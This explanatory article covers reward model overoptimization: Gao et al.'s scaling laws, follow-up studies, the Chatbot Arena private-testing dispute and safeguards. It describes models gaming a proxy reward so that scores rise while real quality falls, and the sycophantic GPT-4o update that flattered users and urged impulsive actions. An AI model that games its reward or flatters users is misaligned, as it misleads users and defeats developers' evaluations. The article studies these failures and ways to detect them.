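Overoptimization means continuing to raise a model's automated score after people's preference for its answers has stopped rising. Finding that point with human votes is expensive because it takes many votes at many stages of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth.

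This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher in each pair as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored the answers.

The gold score rose and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the curves:

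- **Best of n answers:** gold score = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The starting model's score is zero. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. Both parameters depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The second formula fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

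For the best of n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The table shows the first formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
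| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The smaller reward model's own score goes up in every row, because the top score in a larger set of answers is always at least as high as in a smaller one. Someone who saw only that score would think the best of 60,000 was the best result. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000.

Part of the shortfall is ordinary noise. If the score equals the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, then

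expected true gain = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If errors vary as much as quality, half of the gain in score is real, as with the saved versions. Noise of this kind can shrink a gain but not reverse it, so it doesn't explain the later fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the answers become unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the model's scores don't track quality for such unfamiliar answers.

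Larger reward models and more data both raised the gold score, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no improvement over guessing. The size of the language model mattered little. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between the two scores. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this result rests on only those two sizes.

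Penalizing KL divergence stopped the model earlier but didn't otherwise help. At a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues suspect that other training settings could change this. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning produces a much larger divergence than picking the best of n does.

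The main limitation is that no people took part. The experiment measures how far the smaller reward models depart from the gold one, but not any difference between the gold scores and what people want. The language models had undergone supervised fine-tuning before the experiment, so the laws don't cover the step from a base model to an SFT model. That step trains the model to imitate written answers, not to raise a score, so overoptimization probably affects it less.

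### Later work on overoptimization

Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the resulting win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training didn't reduce the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

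Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

One analysis treats fine-tuning as choosing among answers whose quality follows a normal distribution. A model that stays close to its starting point can search only a limited number of answers, and a limited number of comparisons can identify only so good an answer. The lower of these two limits determines how much the model can really improve. Once the model's distance from its starting point, K, exceeds roughly ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, moving further brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimization.

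The gain therefore grows very slowly with more votes. If it is proportional to √(ln M), going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises it by about 15%, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it by another 12%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. Each reward model then picked among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the smallest model's peak gains, barely more than the 99.0% explained by a plain logarithm. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger models. They found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which a developer could do only by collecting human votes. They didn't test human raters or train a language model.

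Developers can also collect new votes during training and update the reward model, as Bai and colleagues did weekly. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds would add β × d × ln k to the gold score. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round adds less. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it can't hold for arbitrarily short rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes that retraining on new feedback slows overoptimization but has diminishing returns.

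### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena seems harder to exploit than a fixed reward model because the public writes the prompts and casts the votes. A visitor enters a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better one or declares a tie. If a model reveals its identity, the site discards the vote.

The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, converts the scores to the Elo scale and adds 1,000 points. A model's rank depends on its confidence interval as well as its score, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank. When models are evenly matched, the standard error of a score after n votes is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

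### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that some developers had tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. To identify these models, they asked unnamed models who had made them, collecting 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025. They found 27 private models from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

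One study simulated a developer testing model variants with an average true score of 1,200. According to its summary, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Its detailed account gives a smaller effect, about 50 points from 20 variants.

Arena responded that the result came from an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores differed. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that any developer could test private models if the site had room, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

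The two sides disagree about the size of the gain from picking the best variant mostly because they made different assumptions. If 50 variants are identical, their scores differ only by luck, and a standard error of 6.3 points gives the top scorer an advantage of about 14 points, close to Arena's figure. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a critique of the simulation, also assumes identical variants. For 20 variants to produce a gain of 50 points, their measured scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes each, luck would then account for only about 3 of the 50 points, and the rest would come from choosing a variant that visitors actually preferred.

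Arena is therefore right that luck adds little to a model's score once it has thousands of votes. But a developer with 20 attempts can still rank above an equally good developer with one. The selected model also suits this site's visitors best, and it may not be the most helpful elsewhere.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small live test. They submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked in between. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, and a 17-point difference is unremarkable when each score has a margin of about 20 points. Two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1,097 and 1,059. That 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

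### Training on prompts from the site

A developer can also train on the prompts that visitors send to its models. Testing more private models brings in more prompts. Singh and colleagues' share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% with one model to 19.4% with three.

They fine-tuned one base model three times, changing only the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the same site:

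| Training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Both versions had the same base model and number of training steps, but their results differ by about 204 Elo points. Someone using Arena-Hard to measure what fine-tuning added would get a very different answer from each version.

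Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting. Arena objects that Arena-Hard uses fixed prompts and an automated judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen in live voting. The knowledge test is also inconclusive, because a model can become more helpful without learning more facts. Training on real requests may just prepare a model well to answer them. Human votes on requests from another source would show how much of the gain carries over.

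### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The update had generally done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of behaviour. OpenAI had also given the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those for the existing version, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested for excessive agreement. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

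One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting excessive agreement, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no figures showing how much each change contributed.

The user test wasn't an independent check on this reward, because both relied partly on the same kind of approval. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by agreeing would also do well with new users who liked being agreed with. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when user tests look good, and will add tests for excessive agreement.

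### Which safeguards help

A held-out scorer, one not used in training, can reveal when a model has learned the quirks of the training scorer. It works best when it comes from a different model family and was trained on different raters' judgments, because otherwise the two scorers may make the same mistakes. It is no longer held out once the developer uses it to choose among versions of the model. Even an independent automated scorer needs checking against human judgments, since answers with no useful content have won on automated benchmarks.

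New prompts keep a model from benefiting from memorized answers. This matters even on a site with live visitors, where 7.3% of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. But new prompts don't prevent overoptimization. Picking the best of n answers involves no training on the prompts, and the gold score still fell when n was large enough.

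New raters are a stronger check on a reward model, especially if they compare the base model with versions saved at several points in training. Suppose the reward model's predicted win rate rises from 85% to 95% between two versions, while the win rate from new raters stays at 85%. Then the later training raised the score without making people prefer the model more often. But new raters won't reveal a weakness most people share, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

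Selection is easier to correct than overoptimization. A developer can choose a version with one set of votes and report its win rate on another, which removes the inflation from luck. Similarly, Arena promised that when a developer tests more than ten models at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in. But if the score still includes the votes used for selection, new votes only dilute the inflation. If a model was chosen with 3,000 votes, about half the inflation would remain after another 3,000.

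Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every private result and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Publishing every result would let readers estimate how much of the best result is luck. Suppose 20 versions average an 85% win rate against the base model, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best reaches 92.5%. If each result has a standard error of 2.5 points, chance accounts for about 39% of the variance (2.5²/4²). The best version's lead over the average should then shrink by 39%, from 7.5 points to about 4.6, for an estimated win rate of 89.6%.

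Neither new votes nor full disclosure makes up for unequal effort on the two models, such as trying 20 versions of the fine-tuned model but only one prompt for the base model.
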